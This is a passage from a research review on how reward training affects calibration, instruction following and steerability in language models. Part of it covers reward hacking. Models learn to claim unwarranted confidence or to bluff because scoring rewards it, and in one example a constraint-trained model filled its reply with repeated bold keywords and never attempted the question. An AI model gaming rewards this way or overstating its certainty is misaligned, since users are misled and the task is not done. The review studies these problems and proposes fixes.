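On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to an answer's letter can serve as its confidence, so narrowing and overconfidence can be the same change. Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30% on a group of questions. A is right 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling from these probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.70. Even with an accurate reward, training without a KL penalty therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. At 100%, the model is right 70% of the time instead of 58%, but its confidence in A is 30 points too high.

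OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows worse calibration after post-training, which included PPO. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold, from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model. The report gives no figure for the model between SFT and PPO, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from optimizing the reward.

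The damage to calibration may be easy to undo. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an Anthropic model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. The fix may work because a higher temperature can reverse the way training sharpens probabilities. For example, if a model favors one of two answers by 70 to 30 and training raises those odds to the power 2.5, the probability of the favored answer rises from 70% to 89%. A temperature of 2.5 returns it to exactly 70%.

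A single temperature can correct the confidences across a whole set of answers only if training exaggerated them in roughly the same way and kept their order. That condition held well enough in Anthropic's test, which suggests that the model still had most of the information about its uncertainty. The condition may not hold elsewhere. *Predicting vs. Acting* found that RLHF models ranked the next word of human text less accurately than base models did, and changing the temperature can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

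#### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see token probabilities, only phrases such as "I'm certain" or "it may be", or a percentage if they ask for one. A model generates these words like any others, so they need not match its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for several RLHF models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, confidence stated on request was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. Poorly calibrated token probabilities are therefore weak evidence that an assistant's expressions of confidence will mislead users.

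Reward models can also distort how confident a dialogue model claims to be. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached confidence scores to replies and found that reward models tended to rate replies higher when the stated confidence was high, whatever the quality of the reply. A dialogue model trained on such a reward can get a higher reward by claiming to be sure, without getting more answers right. The team lowered calibration error with two methods, training the reward model on examples with stated confidence and adjusting the reward during PPO. Both kept performance close to that of ordinary PPO.

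Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar penalty for hedging. A reward model scored answers lower when they contained expressions of uncertainty, and the human preference data was also biased against them. The models they tested seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, and when the researchers prompted them to express confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

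#### Rewards for admitting doubt

An automatic check of correctness avoids the human dislike of hedging, but it can encourage guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess can never score lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring, which most benchmarks use, teaches models to bluff. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3 × (1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so "I don't know" is the better reply when p is lower.

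Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and train it on

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost points. With an honest q, the average reward works out at p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to choose a worse answer just because it can be more certain that the answer is wrong. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness made calibration worse, while this reward improved it with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that the training had not covered.

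## Whether reward training improves formatting and instruction following

Developers often credit reward training with making models better at following instructions. That can mean that a model obeys explicit constraints more often, presents its answers in a way raters like, or understands requests better. Suppose someone asks for five causes of stress in under 50 words. A program can test obedience by counting the causes and the words. Researchers can test presentation by showing raters the same five causes as a sentence and as a list. Understanding is harder to isolate, and the best evidence for it would be success on kinds of request that never appeared in training, including vague ones where the model has to work out what the person wants.

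A rater's preference for one reply over another reflects formatting, instruction following and other qualities together. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tried using a dataset that pairs each instruction with a preferred and a rejected reply to test programs that check instruction following. It found the dataset unreliable for this because a preferred reply does not necessarily follow the instruction.

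### InstructGPT

In its 2022 InstructGPT experiments, OpenAI compared SFT alone with SFT followed by PPO on the wide range of requests that customers sent to its models. Earlier researchers had used the same approach for narrower tasks such as summarisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that about 40 contractors supplied the example replies and rankings. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Labellers then compared the models' replies to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

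Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

The labellers also recorded whether each reply satisfied any explicit constraint, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT satisfied these constraints more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to attempt the wrong task. GPT-3 had received neither SFT nor PPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. InstructGPT still struggled with several constraints at once and requests for a summary of a set number of sentences.

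A toxicity test gives a clearer view of what PPO added. The researchers asked each model to complete sentences, with an instruction to be either respectful or as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive | Difference |
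| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| SFT | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| PPO | 0.205 | 0.427 | 0.222 |

SFT lowered toxicity under both instructions but barely changed the instruction's effect on toxicity. After PPO, that effect was about four times as large, nearly all because the model complied with the request to be offensive. The same pattern appeared at 6 billion parameters but was much weaker at 1.3 billion.

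#### Losses on standard tasks

PPO made the model worse at several established language model benchmarks. To fix this, OpenAI combined each PPO update with ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight times as many of these examples as reinforcement learning episodes. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

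| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with original text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing the original training text into fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance and hardly affected the labellers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the lost performance did not return and the reward dropped sharply. This may be because the penalty applies only to the model's replies to the training prompts, so it does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of text.

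### SFT, DPO and PPO on the same data

OpenAI's data and models were private. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an open version of the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used 10,000 examples for SFT and 10,000 human comparisons for the reward model. Crowdworkers compared each model's replies with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

| Model | Win rate, human judges |
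| --- | --- |
| LLaMA base model | 6.5% |
| SFT | 44.3% |
| SFT, best of 1,024 replies by reward | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

SFT accounts for almost four fifths of the total gain and PPO for the rest. The researchers tested DPO only with a pool of prompted language models acting as simulated judges. DPO and PPO tied at 46.8%, ten points above SFT.

Presentation probably explains part of PPO's lead. The average reply grew from 278 characters after SFT to 637 after PPO. (The researchers write "637 tokens", but they capped replies at 300 tokens.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five in one sentence. The PPO model gave a numbered list of five and explained each in a sentence or two. Both replies give the five causes requested, but the PPO reply is easier to scan.

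A comparison with ChatGPT suggests that reply length can strongly affect win rates. Crowdworkers gave the small PPO model a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT when the researchers had prompted ChatGPT to keep its replies under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, a related test with a slightly different automatic judge, ChatGPT without that instruction won 89% of its comparisons, while the PPO model won 44%.

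#### Preference scores and obedience move apart

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, with each algorithm on five preference datasets. Their instruction-following score is the average of three tests: two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges replies, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether replies obey explicit constraints. The SFT model scored 44.2.

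| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange votes | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes between chatbots) | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| HH-RLHF (human comparisons from Anthropic) | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 52.8 | 54.4 |

All ten models beat the SFT model, and the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PPO led DPO by only 0.1 points on average, but it was 3.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 to judge replies. For the averages to be nearly equal, PPO must have scored at least about three points lower than DPO on IFEval, which measures how often replies obey constraints.

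The two kinds of score also diverged within a single run. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes over the prompts instead of one, its AlpacaEval 2 score, which is based on GPT-4's judgments, kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after about half a pass and then fell. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while the model got worse at following instructions.

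The reward models were better at selecting replies that GPT-4 would prefer than replies that obeyed constraints. When each of four reward models picked the best of 16 replies from the SFT model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 5.0 to between 19.0 and 22.4, while IFEval accuracy rose from 43.4% to between 46.6% and 51.0%. Preference rewards therefore improve instruction following modestly, as a side effect, but overoptimisation can reverse the gain.

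### How IFEval scores a reply

IFEval uses only constraints that a short program can check, so it needs no human or model judges. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a ban on commas or an answer entirely in lower case. They wrote 541 prompts, each with at least one of these constraints.

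One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program counts the words and marks the length constraint as obeyed. It does not check whether the name is right or whether all three items are present.

The benchmark reports both instruction-level accuracy, the share of constraints obeyed, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts where the reply obeys every constraint. A reply that obeys two of a prompt's three constraints earns two thirds of the credit at the instruction level and none at the prompt level.

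Each measure also has a strict and a loose version. Suppose the prompt asks for a particular closing sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold. Under strict scoring, the formatting marks make the reply fail. Under loose scoring, the program also checks the reply with its asterisks, first line, last line, or any combination of these removed, and gives credit if any version passes. This prevents openings such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a reply that exceeds a word limit if deleting a line makes it short enough.

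In late 2023, GPT-4's responses met every constraint in 77% of prompts under strict scoring. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

### Using the checks as rewards

A program that scores replies for a benchmark can also supply the reward in training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attached up to six compatible constraints to each ordinary request and trained models with GRPO. The reward adds up the constraints a reply obeys, so a reply that obeys three out of five gets a higher reward than one that obeys two.

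Most of their runs started from versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table shows the released model at each stage, followed by two models with the new constraint training. IFBench is the team's own test of constraints absent from training, and AlpacaEval 2 again measures an automatic judge's preference.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
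| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 after verifiable rewards (final) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO, then constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, then constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

In the released model, DPO raised IFEval accuracy by 8.3 points, and the reinforcement learning stage raised it by only 1.3. When the reward focused on constraints, reinforcement learning added 11.1 points to the DPO model's accuracy. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much of the training targets constraints.

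The Qwen model gives the clearest evidence here that following constraints is different from presenting a reply well. It had no SFT or preference training. It followed constraints more often than the final Tülu 3 model, but the judge almost never preferred its replies.

The way models learn from the checks also matters. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and checking programs. For DPO, they paired replies that met every constraint with replies that broke at least one. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8%. Starting from the DPO model, the figures were 79.7% and 89.7%, and the extra round of DPO slightly lowered the model's score. On IFBench, GRPO led by only 3.4 points when training started from the SFT model and 1.3 points when it started from the DPO model. One difficulty for DPO was a shortage of good examples,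 because even the best of the five models that supplied replies satisfied every constraint only 26% of the time.

Constraint training also worked on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, raising the instruction-tuned version's score from 61.7% to 74.5% on IFEval and from 16.7% to 44.6% on IFBench. IFEval is a less trustworthy measure for Olmo 3 because it is one of six tests that Karouzos and colleagues list as sharing 7% to 30% of their material with the model's post-training data.

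### Constraints and requests that training did not cover

IFEval tests only 25 types of constraint, and developers often generate training data from the same list. A high score may therefore reflect practice on those types. IFBench has 58 new types, attached to 300 requests from real users. One requires two statements for every question in the reply, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

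Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between the two tests does not prove this on its own, because the team deliberately chose hard constraints. A model could correctly interpret an instruction to use a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and still miscount.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing only the numbers. They trained models on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested them on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Some of what the models learned was therefore tied to particular values rather than to the general idea of a limit.

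Still, much of the learning transferred. The training constraints did not overlap with those in IFBench, yet the Tülu model's accuracy rose from 7% to 48% on IFBench's word-manipulation constraints and from 13% to 37% on its sentence constraints. The team had designed the training constraints to cover underlying skills such as copying and counting, and a wider variety of constraints improved the results. This is good evidence of a general skill at following precise rules, but that skill is only part of understanding a request.

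Evidence that reward training broadens a model's understanding of instructions is mostly anecdotal. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote one, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. But when asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. OpenAI's researchers selected these prompts to illustrate particular behaviour and note that GPT-3 could perform such tasks with more careful prompting. Kirk and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that RLHF models handle multi-step instructions better than SFT models, but they tested only a single family of small models.

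Many requests also contain instructions that no short program can check, such as a request for a funny tone. FollowBench, a test that covers style, situation and content as well as format, uses a language model as the judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench to test whether training carries over to such instructions. Using a judge allows the test to cover more kinds of instruction, but brings back the risk that a well-presented reply will score well even if it doesn't follow the instructions.

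### When obeying the constraint replaces answering the question

A model can satisfy every constraint in a request without attempting the task. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not attempt the problem.

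To measure this, the team removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each reply answered what was left. The model's replies scored higher before constraint training than after. The constraint check accurately measures whether a reply meets the constraint, but it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the reply.

They tried to correct this by adding a general reward model. If V is the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score, a reply that obeys at least one constraint receives

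V + 1 if S is above 7

V − 0.5 otherwise

Under the combined reward, a reply that satisfies none of the constraints gets no bonus, however pleasant it is. Training with this reward raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.3 back to 31.6, close to the 33.5 before constraint training. IFEval accuracy was 86.1%, five points above the starting model. But accuracy on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, was 30%, compared with 44.6% under the checks alone and 25.5% at the start. About three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost, although a difference in training length may account for some of that.

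### The view that fine-tuning mostly selects a style

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a base model already has nearly all the abilities of an assistant, and that fine-tuning mainly selects a way of talking. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA* (2023), where they produced a capable assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The models' predictions mostly matched, and the differences were concentrated in stylistic words, such as those in openings and disclaimers. The researchers also got base models to behave much like assistants using only a fixed prompt with a few examples.

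Several of the results above fit this view. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, human judges rated SFT on 52,000 examples no higher than SFT on 10,000 (40.7% against 44.3%). When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO with 14 preference datasets, scores on factual knowledge stayed within about a point of one another. The experiments in which a few inserted words steered a base model toward assistant-like continuations also fit this view.

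The idea that fine-tuning only teaches style does not explain as well how models learn to follow precise constraints. If a model only needs to learn a style, methods that select a small, high-quality subset of the fine-tuning data should work. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested such methods and found that they improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. The researchers conclude that instruction following depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of each example. The large IFBench gains on word and sentence constraints are also hard to describe as a change of style.

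Neither result shows that training created a new ability. Reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model already produces sometimes, so the Qwen base model must sometimes have obeyed the constraints, by chance or by skill. A direct test would put a few examples in each prompt, draw several hundred replies per prompt from a base model, and count the prompts for which at least one reply passes the checks. If the base model nearly always succeeds within that many attempts, constraint training mostly makes an existing ability reliable, but if it rarely succeeds on prompts where the trained model does, training has extended what the model can do.

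Either way, a user who gets one reply benefits from the added reliability. The evidence for better instruction following is strongest when programs that check the constraints supply the reward, because a program also measures the result and the gains extend to constraints outside the training set. Learned preference rewards have stronger evidence for improving presentation than for improving instruction following. The evidence that either kind of reward improves understanding is weakest, since few of these experiments tested it separately.

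## Whether the model becomes easier or harder to steer

Limits on length or layout are easy to follow because they rarely conflict with what a model would have written anyway, but requests for a point of view, persona or tone can go against its defaults. Most of the diversity results so far come from neutral prompts, so they only show those defaults. Suppose an assistant suggests a meat dish to everyone who asks for a recipe. This narrow default does little harm to a vegan if the assistant changes its suggestion when told about the diet. If it still suggests meat, the vegan can no longer steer it.

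Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish "default collapse", a narrow default, from "steerability loss", a weakening response to instructions. A model can have either without the other. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models survey questions, then told them to write statements as people with particular opinions. The models were easier to steer towards the opinion they had chosen in the survey 51.5% of the time, close to chance.

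### Training a model to favour one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models to take one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism.

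For each value, the team trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs per setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They tested the models on questions held out of training, including every question about work or family.

The default test gives the model a question with no hint about which side to take. The steering test describes one side as a principle and tells the model to answer by it, even if it would normally recommend something else. A question counts as steerable only if the model obeys the instruction for each side, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero. The recognition test describes a side and asks which of the two answers expresses it. These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs:

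| | Before training | After SFT | After further training on recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the model picked the trained side almost every time, whatever the instruction. The results for work and family were nearly identical, so the model had learned a general leaning rather than the answers to particular questions.

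The DPO runs show that a model can almost always choose one side by default and still follow instructions to take the other. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained side by default at every setting of β, the weight of the KL penalty. (The paper reports the inverse of β.) At β = 2, the model followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions. At β = 0.05, it did so on fewer than 25%.

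In the RLHF runs, weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.02 raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 52% to 90%. Steerability fell during training at every β, and faster when β was small. Disagreement among annotators did little to keep the default answers varied. At β = 0.001, when 75% of the preference labels favoured one side, 93% of default answers took that side, about the same as the 92% with unanimous labels, because the reward model scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With a 55% majority, the share was 70%.

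#### Replies in the model's own words

The models lost much less steerability when they wrote free-form answers. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. When told to argue against its trained side, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after. Its replies still leaned the way the user had asked, although it followed both instructions on fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice questions. Training had used only multiple-choice questions, so the model probably learned, in part, which kind of option to pick.

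The effect of the KL penalty also changed. Under RLHF, the average free-text steering score fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5. The drop depended on how long the model was trained rather than on a weak penalty, since the final score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 but 5.38 at the weaker β = 0.001. The evidence that a weaker penalty makes a model harder to steer therefore comes from multiple-choice questions. At both settings, the judge also rejected about a third of the free-text answers as malformed, so RLHF had damaged the model's writing more generally.

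#### Whether the model recognises the requested answer

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't recognise which answer fits, or because it recognises the right answer but still gives its default one. In these experiments, most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition had also failed. The team then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. Steerability returned to 95%. The default mostly stayed on the trained side, but it dropped to 35% in one of the twelve runs. Free-text steering also recovered, to 6.63.

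This is good evidence that the loss is easy to reverse, but weaker evidence that failed recognition causes failed steering. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, as Dierking and colleagues point out, and recognition training includes correct answers for both sides, so it comes close to direct practice at being steered. Before any training, Llama 3.1 followed instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so passing that test cannot be a precondition for following instructions.

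Results from a second dataset are another reason for doubt. The team repeated the SFT experiment with American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

#### How far the results extend

Except in the runs with disagreeing annotators, the training labels favoured the same side on every question, and no training prompt included an instruction to take the other side. Developers' ordinary training data contains many requests that the model should follow regardless of its default, which may keep it steerable. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models.

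Their version of RLHF was also unusual because it calculated the average reward and the KL penalty exactly from the two permitted answers to each question, whereas ordinary PPO samples replies and learns from their scores. The RLHF models often gave the two answer letters less than half of their total probability, and the multiple-choice scores are based only on that share. The SFT result is more secure because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability. The team ran each setting once, so the experiments don't show how much results would vary between runs.

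### Steering with examples

People can steer a model without stating what they want, for instance by pasting in three of their own emails and asking for a fourth. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's ability to use such information in-context steerability, and distinguishes it from the more familiar use of examples to show a model which task to perform. Someone's earlier survey answers should change the model's guess about their next one, whereas a few translated sentences show the model that the task is translation without changing what a good translation is.

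They built more than 90 tasks of this kind and compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Fine-tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. On ordinary tests of ability run the same way, fine-tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The fine-tuned models had therefore not lost the general ability to learn from examples.

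Some of the damage is overconfidence, with the model giving too little probability to answers other than its top guess. In one task, the models saw up to about twenty of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and predicted the next one. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer, calculated from the published losses, fell from about 22% to under 2%, and its calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.223.

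Sorensen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or focuses too much on tasks with one right answer. They did not test these explanations, and because they compared base models with finished products, they could not isolate the effect of reward training.

### Personas and writing style

Models trained on preferences can be easier to steer when the prompt states the viewpoint. Liu and colleagues had each model write 50 statements for a persona such as "a political liberal who supports increased military spending". GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt. All the models in this table are based on Llama 2. Diversity is the mean embedding distance between statements for the same persona, averaged here over the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

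| Model | Statements that match the requested opinion | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 2, SFT | 81.1% | 0.53 |
| Tülu 2, DPO | 87.8% | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 chat, RLHF | 90.3% | 0.38 |

The models that followed the persona more reliably also gave less varied replies in that persona. The comparison between the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2 is better evidence than the comparison with Llama 2 chat, which Meta trained on different data. Llama 2 chat's lead over the Tülu 2 models may therefore have nothing to do with RLHF.

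Models were 9.7% less steerable toward personas whose opinion was uncommon in their group, and they sometimes reverted to the stereotypical view despite the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the requested opinion every time for typical political personas but 83.5% of the time for unusual ones. RLHF improved steerability more for opinions associated with liberals and women.

A similar problem appears with style. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. When told only to make a text harder to read, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. It did worse when asked to make text harder but less formal than when asked to make it harder and more formal.

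The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on how close each rewrite came to the requested levels of difficulty and formality. The average distance from the target fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Picking the best of 128 attempts by the model without this training still left an average distance of 0.210.

Side effects did not improve, scoring 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. The score before training is misleadingly low because the untrained model avoided side effects on 13% of prompts by copying the source text unchanged. After training, requests for harder but less formal text no longer caused more side effects than requests for harder and more formal text, mostly because side effects on the latter had grown from 0.22 to 0.32.

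*AntiPaSTO* (2026) tests control by changing a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. In the Think line, it fell from 4.2 after SFT to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The base model scored zero and even the best score is very low, so these results are weak evidence about which stage preserves control.

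### Why temperature has less effect

A user who wants a different reply can also turn up the sampling temperature T, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If the odds are 3 to 1 in a base model, a temperature of 1.5 reduces them to about 2 to 1. If they are 99 to 1 in a fine-tuned model, the same temperature reduces them to about 21 to 1, and the model still picks the likelier of the two tokens more than 95% of the time.

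Reducing the odds from 99:1 to 3:1 would take a temperature of about 4.2. A token that used to be a million times less likely than the most likely token would then be only 27 times less likely. A vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of such tokens, so the text would be gibberish. This would explain why text-davinci-002, in Janus's tests, kept to its template as the temperature rose and then broke down into nonsense.

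Fine-tuned models have a low branching factor, so at many points in a reply a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. This makes the models steadier under loose sampling, although small models remain fairly sensitive. When Yang and colleagues loosened the sampling settings, exam accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 54.0% to 37.0% for its base version.

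#### Creative and factual prompts

RLHF reduces the effect of temperature more on some prompts than on others. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers sampled 25 replies to each of ten creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and ten factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They used temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and measured word overlap between replies with Self-BLEU. With each round of RLHF, raising the temperature varied the factual replies less, but after several rounds it still varied the creative replies about as much as it had after SFT.

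Most users would want this, since a setting that varies the poems should not change the answer to a question about a capital city. But twenty prompts are a small sample, and Self-BLEU compares wording, so the poems could have expressed the same ideas in different words.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also found that raising the temperature still increases diversity on creative tasks, within limits. It increased the diversity of stories from an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 about as much as it did for a version trained to write varied stories. The ordinary model's stories at a temperature of 1.2 were still less varied than the specially trained model's at 0.8. For the specially trained model, higher temperatures slightly increased variety in names, style and tone but hardly changed the range of genres. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*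 (2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1.

Fine-tuning can reduce variety much more than normal changes in sampling do. When Karouzos and colleagues moved the Olmo 3 base model from its recommended settings to the lower temperature used in their study, embedding diversity fell by 11%, compared with 62% after SFT in the Think line. They loosened top-p at the same time, which probably offset some of the effect of the lower temperature.

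Raising the temperature helps more when the reply is a single choice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents from particular demographic groups. At low temperatures, the answers to several questions converged on one option. Higher temperatures largely relieved this and brought the answers closer to those of the real population, but also produced more invalid replies. The risk of that kind of error grows with each token in a long reply.

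### When the reward depends on the instruction

Differences in what earns the reward may help explain why training improves obedience to explicit constraints in some cases and reduces steerability in others. When a program checks a word limit, a 60-word reply succeeds under one prompt and fails under another, so the model has to use the instruction. Chang and colleagues' reward for style works the same way. In most of Dierking and colleagues' runs, the training signal favoured the same side on nearly every question, so the model could do well while ignoring the rest of the prompt. Ordinary preference training falls between these cases because raters reward replies that do what the user asked but also reward some traits whatever the request. Their preference for replies that follow the request would explain why PPO made InstructGPT respond much more strongly to instructions about tone.

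A model with a narrow default can still obey constraints. For example, a model that gives everyone the same 40-word answer will satisfy every request for fewer than 50 words. A model with a narrow default can also take another side on request, as in the DPO runs with a strong KL penalty. The default is a bigger problem for people who steer by example or want a rare combination of traits, because limited evidence then has to override the model's strong expectation.

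Training that protects this flexibility can leave a model poor at following instructions about length. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on their collection of varied tasks, and the resulting models usually learned from examples as well as the base models did. But they often failed to comply when people asked for an answer "in five words" or "in a couple of paragraphs".

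## Whether variety can be kept without losing quality

Protecting variety can lower quality, as it did for Sorensen and colleagues, but how much depends partly on which replies are available. In the four-reply example, the first reply scores 1.0 and the second 0.9. A model that gives each half the time averages 0.95, which is 0.05 less than if it always gave the first. If both replies scored 1.0, the same variety would not lower the average. More variety therefore has to lower quality only once a model has used up the variety available among equally good replies. A model that nearly always says 7 when asked for a random number from 0 to 10 could vary its answers much more without losing quality.

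### The quality-diversity frontier

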